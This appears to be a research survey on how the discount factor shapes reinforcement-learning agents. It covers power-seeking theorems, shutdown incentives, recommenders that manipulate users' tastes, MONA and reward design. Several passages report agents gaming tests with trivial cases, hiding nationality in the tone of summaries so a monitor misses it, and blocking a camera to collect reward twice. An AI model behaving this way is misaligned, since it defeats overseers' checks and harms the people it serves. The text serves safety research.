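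The same thing can happen in a task that looks like pure prediction. In the same paper's other test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best predictions are zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the variation in the other on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error and lowers the next step's error by the other number's full variance. The program's own training does not count this later benefit. The outer loop scores each program by its error on the last step of an interval, which is smaller if the program made the distorted prediction on the step before.

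In a simulation of content recommendation, systems trained with population-based training changed users' interests earlier, faster and by more than systems trained without it. This shows that the training method can change how much a system learns to influence users, even when its reward and γ stay the same. The simulation was designed so that recommendations would affect users, so it can't show how common the effect is in real services.

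A company could create a similar outer loop without any special algorithm. Suppose it trained many versions of a one-step recommender and kept the ones with the highest engagement after a month. That selection would favour versions that had changed users' tastes in ways that raised engagement, even though the company could truthfully report that it trained each one with γ = 0.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment on every step. If there are more copies than steps between the outer loop's comparisons, a learner that changes one copy won't return to it soon enough to benefit. Context swapping worked in the two simple tests but not in the recommendation simulation. It also assumes that the copies don't affect one another, which would be hard to arrange for users who talk to each other.

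### Keeping options open as γ approaches 1

An agent that expects to earn reward for a long time can also gain by preserving its ability to act. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies when this holds across many possible reward functions.

Imagine a robot that can either shut down or go into a hallway. From the hallway it can stay put or enter one of three rooms and remain there. Shutting down counts as a state with its own reward on every later step. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and evenly from between 0 and 1. If z is the reward for being shut down, h is the hallway's reward and M is the highest reward among the rooms, shutting down is optimal when

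z > h + γ · max(0, M − h).

Averaging over the random rewards gives a probability of ½ − 0.3γ. With 99 rooms instead of three, it is about ½ − 0.49γ.

| γ | Chance that shutdown is optimal, 3 rooms | Chance that shutdown is optimal, 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 5.9% |
| 0.99 | 20.3% | 1.5% |
| limit at 1 | 20% | 1.0% |

When γ is near 0, only the next state matters, and shutdown is as likely as the hallway to have the higher reward. When γ is near 1, the short time in the hallway has little effect on the total, so shutdown is optimal only if it has a higher reward than every place where the robot could stay instead.

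Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over a distribution of reward functions, of the best return the agent could get from there, leaving out the state's own reward and adjusting for the effective horizon. Their formula is

power = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (V*(s) − R(s)),

where V*(s) is the optimal value of state s and R(s) is its reward. With the same even distribution of rewards, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of ½. A state from which it can stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of ⅔, the average of the higher of two rewards.

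They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states, so their results don't require an even distribution. One action "tends" to be optimal over another if it is optimal in at least as many of these permutations. For the robot with three rooms, if all the rewards are different and only the long-run average matters, shutdown is optimal in one-fifth of the permutations.

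What they prove depends on γ:

| Discount factor | Result | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Every γ from 0 to 1 | Actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal and to lead to more power | One action's options must contain a copy of the other's, including the states passed through on the way |
| γ = 1, meaning average reward | Optimal policies tend to end up in larger sets of long-run outcomes | Only the long-run outcomes need to match |
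| γ close enough to 1 | An action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 still does so | The distribution of rewards is fixed |

The first condition is hard to meet outside very regular environments. Turner and colleagues expect the second to hold in many more environments, because the agent can often reach several similar places. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught leads to one final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes available. For most permutations of a reward function over these states, an agent that maximizes average reward will therefore avoid being caught immediately.

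The result for γ slightly below 1 is about power, and Turner and colleagues leave its link to optimal actions for later work. For a single reward function, Blackwell's theorem shows that every discounted-optimal policy above the Blackwell threshold also has the highest average reward. But the threshold varies between reward functions, so the theorem doesn't give one γ below 1 that is above the threshold for all of them. The paper includes an environment in which going to a more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

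Counting the permutations of a reward function doesn't predict which one designers will choose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. A high γ favours survival only if the agent can expect more reward from continuing the episode than from ending it. Some ordinary reward functions favour ending it, as the one for the vehicle stuck behind an obstacle did at high γ.

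The theorems also cover only optimal policies in finite problems where the agent can observe the state. Training may never find the plan that avoids shutdown, or may produce habits that no longer earn reward when circumstances change. Turner and colleagues say that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in large environments, although they expect the main conclusions to generalise. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the theory to a wider class of decision-making procedures that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing their parameters. He argues that useful training processes often have this property. This weakens the objection that the theory applies only to perfect optimisers, but the extended theory still counts possible parameter settings rather than measuring what training produces.

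### How much an agent would pay to avoid shutdown

For a given reward function, we can calculate how much reward an agent would give up to stay in operation. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward per step, and someone will switch it off after this step unless it gives up some reward to prevent this. Staying on is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1 − γ), so the agent would give up as much as 9 units at γ = 0.9, 99 at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999. Even if the chance of being switched off is only 1%, the agent with γ = 0.999 would give up almost 10 units to prevent it.

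The philosopher Elliott Thornley proves a more general result in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). Under innocuous-seeming conditions on an agent's preferences, a more patient agent will sacrifice more to influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. The agent can try to cause the press as well as prevent it. Thornley also uses the theorems to look for solutions, because the conclusion may not hold for an agent that violates one of the conditions.

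Lowering γ reduces how much reward an agent would give up to avoid shutdown. An agent with γ = 0.5 would still give up as much as 1 unit of reward to stay on, and if resisting shutdown didn't reduce its reward, it would resist at any γ above 0. At γ = 0 it would have no reason to resist, but it would also have no reason to do anything useful that is rewarded only later.

### One-step training with an overseer's forecast

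Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the benefits of γ = 0 without this loss. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. On each step, the agent maximises

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The training algorithm passes no reward back from later steps to earlier ones. Any planning has to come from the overseer's forecast.

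In the fishery example, a one-step plan can match an infinite-horizon plan if it ends with the right terminal value. Approval can play a similar role. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a one-step agent is optimal if approval equals the future value under an optimal policy, and that it does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the future value under the expert's policy. "Value" here means the return from the stated reward, which may not capture what people want.

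The recommender would no longer benefit from changing tastes, because each of the first three items loses 3 compared with serving present tastes, and the later gains don't count. The overseer doesn't have to notice the plan, as long as it gives those items no extra approval. But a misleading headline gains 3 immediately, so to prevent it, the overseer has to foresee the loss of trust and subtract more than 3.

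Farquhar and colleagues classify exploits such as the headline as single-step reward hacking, which they don't claim to prevent. They aim to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which the high return requires at least two steps together. They show formally that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the present state, reward and approval, but not the states and rewards that follow. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action.

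The researchers tested the method in three environments. In the first, a language model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A separate model judged whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Because the base model was already good at such problems, they told it to program badly so that training could improve it.

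With ordinary training, the reward for passing the tests also reinforced the choice of tests. After about 500 training steps, the model typically repeated the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, the reward for the code affected only the code-writing step, and the model wrote a working sort. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests than the ordinarily trained model did on its own, but higher on separate, good-quality tests. These results come from ten training runs with each method.

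The second environment was a loan decision. The model summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

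The model trained the ordinary way scored above that level and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe one nationality's finances more negatively than another's, and then to use the tone of the summary in its decision. Changing only the nationality in each application sharply reduced its accuracy. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference. These results come from five runs of each method.

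The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid where the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both in and collect the reward of 1 twice. The approval came from the value function of a policy that did the task properly. When the researchers lengthened the horizon over which the agent maximised reward, it began to block the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but some horizons still gave good results without blocking.

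Training with MONA also reversed the behaviour in an agent that already blocked the camera every time. This supports the explanation based on incentives, because the agent had already discovered the exploit.

### What the overseer may look at

The protection depends on approval being a forecast. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the outcome when a fixed copy of the model made a decision from the summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because that tone influenced the fixed model and raised the approval. The agent still optimized over only one step, but the approval now depended on the outcome.

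An overseer could evaluate an agent's action in several ways. The safest is to ask whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally, which rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out. A less restrictive method is to estimate how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without watching it do so. The least safe is to run the whole episode and use the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

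Krueger and colleagues' results suggest another way for outcomes to influence agents' behaviour. If a developer trained many MONA agents and kept those with the highest final reward, this selection could favour multi-step exploits even though each agent's training did not. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments don't test this.

### What one-step training gives up

An agent that learns only plans its overseer can recognise as good will miss good plans that the overseer can't recognise. When the Go program AlphaGo played "Move 37" against Lee Sedol in 2016, experts at first took it for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. In Go, the restriction has no benefit because the reward is exactly right. It makes more sense when a surprising plan with a high reward could be either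 brilliant or harmful and nobody can tell which.

For this reason, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised better monitoring first. They thought it could be useful where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable, or where future systems might learn plans that people can't evaluate. Training against a monitor is also risky because, as the loan task showed, the agent can learn to avoid detection instead of stopping the behaviour.

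A designer can choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode, but safety and performance don't always change steadily as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's examples, looking two steps ahead instead of one lowers an agent's return from 91 to −91. An agent with a short horizon can also complete the first part of an exploit without planning the rest, because that part happens to bring immediate reward, and then need only a few more steps to finish it.

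The length of a step matters as much as the number of steps. If one step lets an agent write and run a long program, a whole harmful plan can fit inside it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately, but they admit that this could severely limit a very capable system, and that the size of the limit is unknown.

Removing an incentive from training doesn't guarantee that the behaviour it encouraged never appears. A language model may have learned to plan ahead from its earlier training on text, or picked up goals that its later rewards don't directly encourage. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Richard Ngo's argument that short-sighted training may still produce a system that plans internally.

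The experiments are also small. Both language-model tasks have only two steps, and the longer task is a simple grid world. Another environment, with competing bidders, gave no clear result because the ordinarily trained agents never settled into collusion, which the researchers expected MONA to prevent.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined what happens when the overseer is itself a trained model. Heath confirmed the original work's published results from its released result files, without repeating the training runs. Ordinary training led to camera-blocking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

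Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two learned classifiers. One estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, the other the chance that it belonged to the exploit, and the reward was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath attributes the low success rate to the short training rather than to a return of reward hacking. But an agent with so little training may also not have learned enough to exploit anything, so the experiment leaves open whether a learned overseer would still prevent the exploit once the agent became competent.

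## How the intended horizon is stated, inferred and tested

Engineers can't tell whether a discount factor is too low without knowing how much the stakeholder cares about later rewards. Stakeholders rarely express this as a number, so engineers have to ask about it, infer it from behaviour or test for it. They have to consider the reward function at the same time, because the optimal policy depends on both the reward function and γ.

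### The reward and the discount factor form a pair

Suppose customers offer the delivery robot one-off jobs. A job of n steps costs 1 on each step and then earns a bonus B. To the owner, a finished job is worth 10 and the delay doesn't matter, so the robot should accept jobs of up to nine steps and refuse jobs of more than ten. Refusing earns 0, and accepting has a discounted return of

Bγ^n − (1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ).

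An engineer sets the bonus to 10, trains with γ = 0.8 and finds that the robot skips every job longer than four steps. The engineer raises the bonus until the behaviour looks right, at 35.

| Bonus | Longest job accepted at γ = 0.8 | Longest job accepted at γ = 0.99 | Longest job accepted without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 steps | 9 steps | 9 steps |
| 35 | 9 steps | 29 steps | 34 steps |

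If someone later raises γ to 0.99, the robot will spend 29 units on a delivery worth 10, because the engineer changed the bonus to compensate for a low γ. The original bonus would have been right at 0.99.

In any finite problem, some change to the reward can compensate for a change in γ. Turner and colleagues prove that, given a reward function and a γ between 0 and 1, one can construct a reward function for any other γ′ in that range with the same optimal policies and the same optimal values. Pitis gives an explicit formula for such a reward:

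R′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ′ × (expected V* of the next state),

where V* is the optimal value of a state and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. For the robot with two rounds, moving from γ = 0.9 to γ′ = 0.4 gives a reward of 5.26 for leaving the depot in either direction, 6.74 for coming back from the right and 4.74 for coming back from the left. The robot goes right at 0.4, as it did at 0.9, but the rewards no longer resemble the payments of 1 and 2. They also depend on the roads, because the formula contains the optimal values. If a road became longer, someone would have to calculate them again.

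### Rewards designed by trial and error

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and step length. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to ask the researchers for the missing details.

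All eight research teams that explained how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, watched it drive and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues warn that this can overfit the reward to the conditions of the test. A designer may tune the reward with short training runs and then train the final agent for longer, or tune it with one algorithm and then use it to compare several, which favors the first. The robot's bonus of 35 shows that a reward can overfit to γ in the same way.

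They accept trial and error in two cases: when the designer is tuning a separate shaping reward, and when the designer learns something new from an agent's behaviour about what the task should reward.

The problem also occurs outside driving. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that Booth and colleagues found in 2023 that practitioners struggled to specify good rewards even in Hungry-Thirsty, a small test problem.

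Language models can now do much of this tuning. In a typical system, a model writes several reward functions as code, the system trains a policy with each one, and the model revises the best reward after seeing the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) puts 14 of these methods into a common framework, compares six of them and tests 30 design choices, only four of which clearly helped. Most generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly change the weights. A language model could therefore raise a bonus from 10 to 35 for the same reason as the engineer, and the chosen reward would suit whatever γ the system used in training.

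High scores didn't guarantee good behaviour in these tests. Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two raters, both among the paper's authors, judged all nine unnatural. The result doesn't depend on fine judgments, because a hand-written policy that hopped while facing backwards earned a comparable reward.

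### What a constant discount factor assumes

Pitis asks which preferences over long-run behaviour count as rational, and whether they imply a constant γ. He compares "prospects", each a starting state and the policy the agent follows from there. His seven axioms are as follows.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Nobody prefers p to q and also q to p |
| Negative transitivity | If p is no better than q, and q is no better than r, then p is no better than r |
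| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third prospect to both options doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If p is better than q and q is better than r, some gamble between p and r is better than q, and another is worse |
| Irrelevance of unrealisable actions | Two policies that produce the same behaviour from a state are equally good there |
| Dynamic consistency | The better plan before an action is still the better plan once the agent has chosen that action |
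| Horizon continuity | Following a plan for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as following it forever as n grows |

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility, under which a person ranks gambles by their average utility. Together with dynamic consistency, they give a recursion similar to the Bellman equation:

utility = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected utility from the next state).

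The seven axioms allow the positive discount factor Γ to depend on the state and the action. A constant γ also satisfies all seven.

Suppose the delivery robot can drive slowly, which earns 1 per step with a 1% chance of breaking down permanently, or fast, which earns 2 per step with a 10% chance. If the discount is the probability of surviving each step, Γ is 0.99 for slow driving and 0.9 for fast driving, so always driving slowly is worth 100 and always driving fast is worth 20. If a designer leaves the breakdowns out of the model and applies the same γ to both, fast driving is worth twice as much as slow driving at every γ.

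Pitis's formula can make the right policy optimal. With γ′ = 0.99, it gives a reward of 1 for driving slowly, −7 for driving fast and 0 for parking forever, so driving slowly is correctly optimal. But always driving fast now has a value of −700, which is worse than parking, although its true value is 20 and parking's is 0. As with the cliff paths, the suboptimal policies are ranked in the wrong order, which matters because an agent may never find the optimal policy.

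The discount factor Γ can exceed 1 in some states, as long as later rewards are discounted in the long run. Earlier economic theories ruled this out because repeating the same action forever would make the utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that such repetition may be impossible. In chess, for example, a pawn can't make the same move twice, so an endless series of such moves doesn't need a finite utility.

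### Preferences that reverse as time passes

Asking a stakeholder for points of indifference is one way to learn their time weighting. Knox and colleagues use this method for risk, looking for the collision probability at which driving is no better than staying parked. It also works for delay. If a stakeholder finds 1 unit now as good as 1.5 units in 100 steps, then 1.5γ^100 = 1 and γ is about 0.996.

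A second question tests whether a constant γ fits. With γ = 0.996, 1 unit now should be as good as about 5 units (1.5⁴) in 400 steps. If the stakeholder answers 3 instead, no constant γ fits both answers. Both do fit hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward after t steps a weight of 1/(1 + kt), with k = 0.005. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites extensive behavioural research finding that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than a constant γ does.

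Hyperbolic discounting can make a person abandon a plan without learning anything new. In Skalse and Abate's example, a gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16 on the next step, and the benefit on the step after that is 30. With k = 1, the weights are 1, ½ and ⅓, so the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

and the person buys the membership. One step later, the remaining plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home.

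This can't happen with a constant γ. The full plan is worth −1 + γ(−16 + 30γ), which is positive only if −16 + 30γ, the value of exercising once the person has the membership, is also positive. Constant-γ discounting, called exponential discounting, is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

An agent meant to respect hyperbolic preferences could therefore do three things in this example. It could buy the membership and exercise, following the preferences it started with. It could buy the membership and then go home, following its preferences at each moment. Or it could foresee that it won't exercise and not buy the membership at all. Skalse and Abate call these policies resolute, naïve and sophisticated, respectively. With a constant γ, all three kinds of policy are optimal, but otherwise the stakeholder or the engineer has to choose among them.

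Hyperbolic answers can be rational. Suppose the robot breaks down at a constant rate λ that its owner doesn't know. Its chance of surviving for a time t is e^(−λt), and averaging this over an exponential distribution of possible rates with mean k gives exactly 1/(1 + kt). If the robot survives for a time s, the owner has evidence that the rate is low, and k falls to k/(1 + ks). With this update, the plan that was best at the start stays best. The reversal at the gym happens because k stays at 1 however much time has passed.

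### Stakeholders who disagree about the future

Reversals can also arise when every stakeholder has a constant γ. Suppose two people own the robot, one with γ = 0.9 and the other with γ = 0.5, and they agree to average their discounted returns. They must choose between a payment of 1 and a payment of 1.8 two steps later.

| When the earlier payment is due | Early payment, average value | Late payment, average value | Joint choice |
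|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.00 | 0.95 | early |
| In 1 step | 0.70 | 0.77 | late |
| In 10 steps | 0.17 | 0.25 | late |

The patient owner always prefers the late payment, and the impatient owner always prefers the early one. When they decide together using the average of their discounts, 0.9^t and 0.5^t, they plan to wait for the late payment but then take the early one when it is due. Their plan changes because the average is not a power of any single number, so it behaves like a non-exponential discount.

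The owners could commit to the plan they made at the start. The impatient owner would then have almost no influence over the distant future, since the patient owner's weight is 99.7% of the total at step 10. They could instead average their discount factors and use 0.7, which removes the reversal but always favours the early payment. Neither solution is neutral, so the owners have to agree on one before anyone can choose a γ.

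### Inferring the reward and γ from behaviour

Instead of asking people, engineers can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from their behaviour. This method usually assumes that each person's discount factor, γ, is known.

Suppose a human driver can either hand over a parcel on the spot for a reward of 1 or drive to a customer for an unknown reward x. An observer sees that the driver goes to customers up to ten steps away and no further, so xγ^10 must be about 1. If the driver's γ is 0.99, x is about 1.11. But an observer who assumes γ = 0.9 will conclude that x is about 2.87.

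If the engineers give a robot this inferred reward and train it with γ = 0.99, it will drive up to 104 steps to reach a customer. If they train it with γ = 0.9, it will make the same choices as the driver, because the errors in the reward and the discount factor cancel. They no longer cancel when the choice is between two parcels now and a customer one step away. The driver takes the parcels, but the robot goes to the customer, which it values at 2.58. Observers therefore need to see choices that vary the amounts as well as the delays.

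Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study people who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. For example, when doctors take patients off ventilators, a more aggressive approach suggests a lower γ. Earlier researchers had shown that the behaviour of two people with different known discount factors can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant. Yao and colleagues show that if the assumed discount factors are wrong, either no reward explains the behaviour or only one does, up to a constant, and that reward may be false.

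Both outcomes can occur with two drivers. Suppose a second driver gives customers the same value x but goes only one step to reach them. If the observer assumes discount factors of 0.99 and 0.5, the first driver's behaviour implies that x is about 1.11 and the second's that it is at least 2, so no value fits both. If the observer assumes 0.9 and 0.35, a value of 2.87 fits both drivers. But a value of 1.11 also fits both if the observer assumes 0.99 and 0.904.

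Real behaviour covers many states, each of which limits the rewards and discount factors that could explain it. In Yao and colleagues' experiments with more than two people, a reward could explain everyone's behaviour only with a small set of discount factors. They think the reward and the discount factors are both often identifiable in practice. Simply extending an existing method could give different people the same discount factor, so they developed two new algorithms. One searches over sets of discount factors. For each set, it looks for a reward that makes everyone's behaviour optimal, with the largest possible margin in the states where their behaviour can be told apart.

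Skalse and Abate show that knowing exactly how a person discounts may not be enough either. They assume unlimited data on a person who usually chooses the better action but sometimes makes mistakes, in tasks that are certain to end. Suppose engineers infer a reward from this person's behaviour and use it with a different discount, such as the γ of a learning algorithm. If the two discounts give different weights to a reward one step away, then in nearly every environment of this kind, for any true reward there is another that would produce the same behaviour in the person but a different policy under the new discount.

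Potential-based shaping helps explain why. If the person's γ is constant, an observer can't tell whether the reward contains a shaping term with the same γ. The term can change the optimal policy under a different discount, as with the robot that stood beside its goal forever.

The theorem shows that a wrong reward can fit the data, though a learning algorithm with good prior knowledge of the reward might still find the right one. The result still means engineers shouldn't assume that a reward inferred from people who discount hyperbolically will keep its meaning when combined with a γ of 0.99.

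### Comparing a ranking with a reward and γ

Instead of inferring a reward, engineers can propose a reward and γ and check them against a stakeholder's judgments. Muslimani and colleagues developed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of a task. The stakeholder compares pairs of trajectories, and the engineers calculate which of each pair has the higher discounted return. The score is

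(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q is the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs that are tied only by return and Y those that are tied only for the stakeholder. The score runs from −1, for opposite rankings, to 1, for identical ones.

Suppose the delivery robot has four possible runs. The quick run earns 10 immediately, and the slow run earns 20 after ten steps. The risky run earns 0, 50 and −50 on its first three steps, and the idle run earns nothing. The owner weights all rewards equally and so ranks the slow run first and the quick run second, with the risky and idle runs tied at 0. Only γ changes between the rows of the table.

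| γ | Ranking by discounted return | Pairs that agree | Pairs that disagree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | quick, risky, slow, idle | 3 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | risky, quick, slow, idle | 2 | 3 | −0.18 |
| 0.8 | quick, risky, slow, idle | 3 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | quick, slow, risky, idle | 4 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | slow, quick, risky, idle | 5 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 1 | slow, quick, risky and idle tied | 5 | 0 | 1.00 |

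At γ = 0.95 the score is below 1 only because the risky run has a slightly higher return than the idle one. At γ = 0.9 only one pair is wrong, but that pair determines which run the agent chooses. The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, so a serious disagreement lowers the score no more than a trivial one.

The method doesn't require a known correct reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the score, and in tasks that never end, neither does potential-based shaping if the trajectories share the same distribution of starting states. The stakeholder can also compare gambles between trajectories. For example, a gamble with a 90% chance of a successful drive (return 10) and a 10% chance of a crash (return −50) has an expected return of 4. Comparing gambles partly answers Pitis's objection that, when judging a single trajectory, it is unclear whether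 to judge what happened or what could have happened.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose between finished reward functions in the Hungry-Thirsty problem. When the practitioners could see the coefficient, they chose rewards that led to good policies 41% more often than when they saw only the reward functions. They also reported a workload about 1.5 times lower, and 82% preferred having the coefficient.

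Designing a reward is harder than choosing between two. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated moon landing. One of the authors, an expert, had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. All the participants could see each clip's return under their current weights, but only six also saw the coefficient.

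Agents trained with those six participants' rewards landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five in the control group. The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test, but the groups were tiny. The control group's mean of 0.20 and standard error of 0.20 would result if one reward function always succeeded and the other four always failed. Workload was 30% lower with the score, but the task still took an average of 44 adjustments, compared with 50 without it.

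To avoid this manual work, the researchers also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. This version replaces "agree" and "disagree" with a number between 1 and −1 that depends on the difference in returns. In three simulated control tasks, the resulting rewards did at least as well as those from the standard method. In a racing game, they produced more distinct driving styles.

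Participants in the moon-landing study changed the reward weights, so the study provides no evidence about how well the score helps people choose γ. To help with that choice, the trajectories must be long enough to include the relevant delays. If every trajectory lasts ten steps, nearly all values of γ between 0.99 and 1 will rank them the same way, and a perfect score will provide little information about rewards 1,000 steps away. An optimiser may also find behaviour unlike any of the trajectories.

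### A sweep over discount factors

A practitioner can look for such surprises by changing only γ while holding the reward, the environment, the step length and the treatment of episode endings fixed. Since small changes in γ matter more near 1, it makes sense to double the effective horizon each time. Doubling from 2 to 1,024 steps gives ten values of γ, from 0.5 to about 0.999. An agent trained to maximise average reward can serve as the far end of the sweep.

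If the problem is small enough to solve exactly, the practitioner can compare the optimal policies at neighbouring values of γ. If the policies differ, repeatedly testing the midpoint will locate a switching point. If they match, the policy may still change and change back between those values, as in the hazard fork. For two policies the practitioner already suspects, it is safer to find every γ at which their discounted returns are equal.

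In a large problem, the practitioner has to train several agents at each γ, and differences in behaviour may come from failures of learning. To detect some of these failures, the practitioner can record the rewards each policy earns on each step and calculate its return under every γ in the sweep, which requires no further training. The recordings need to be long enough that any later rewards would have little effect on the return, which can mean several effective horizons.

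A policy is not optimal for its own objective if a policy trained at a different γ gets a higher return on that objective. With Tessler and Mannor's hopping robot, agents trained at γ = 0.99 had a higher undiscounted score than agents trained without discounting. The change in behaviour between 0.99 and 1 therefore came from the learning algorithm, and asking stakeholders which behaviour they preferred would have revealed nothing about how they weigh earlier rewards against later ones.

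After removing such cases, the practitioner can show stakeholders one example of each distinct behaviour, with the discount factors and scores hidden. The examples should start from the same situation and continue long enough to include the late consequences. For the recommender that can influence its users, stakeholders would see one system that shows a misleading headline, one that serves the user's present tastes and one that changes those tastes.

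If stakeholders choose the system that serves present tastes, the result is fragile because only a narrow range of γ produces it. If they reject every behaviour in the γ sweep, the practitioner should change the reward.

One problem usually leaves a wide range of discount factors, but several problems together can narrow it. If the delivery robot's owner wants the highest long-run income, the original two rounds only require γ to be above ½, while the five-step loops require it to be above 0.841. For the one-off jobs with a bonus of 10, the robot accepts nine-step jobs only if γ is above about 0.98. A γ of 0.99 meets all three conditions. If the ranges did not overlap, the owner would need a different reward or something other than a constant discount factor.
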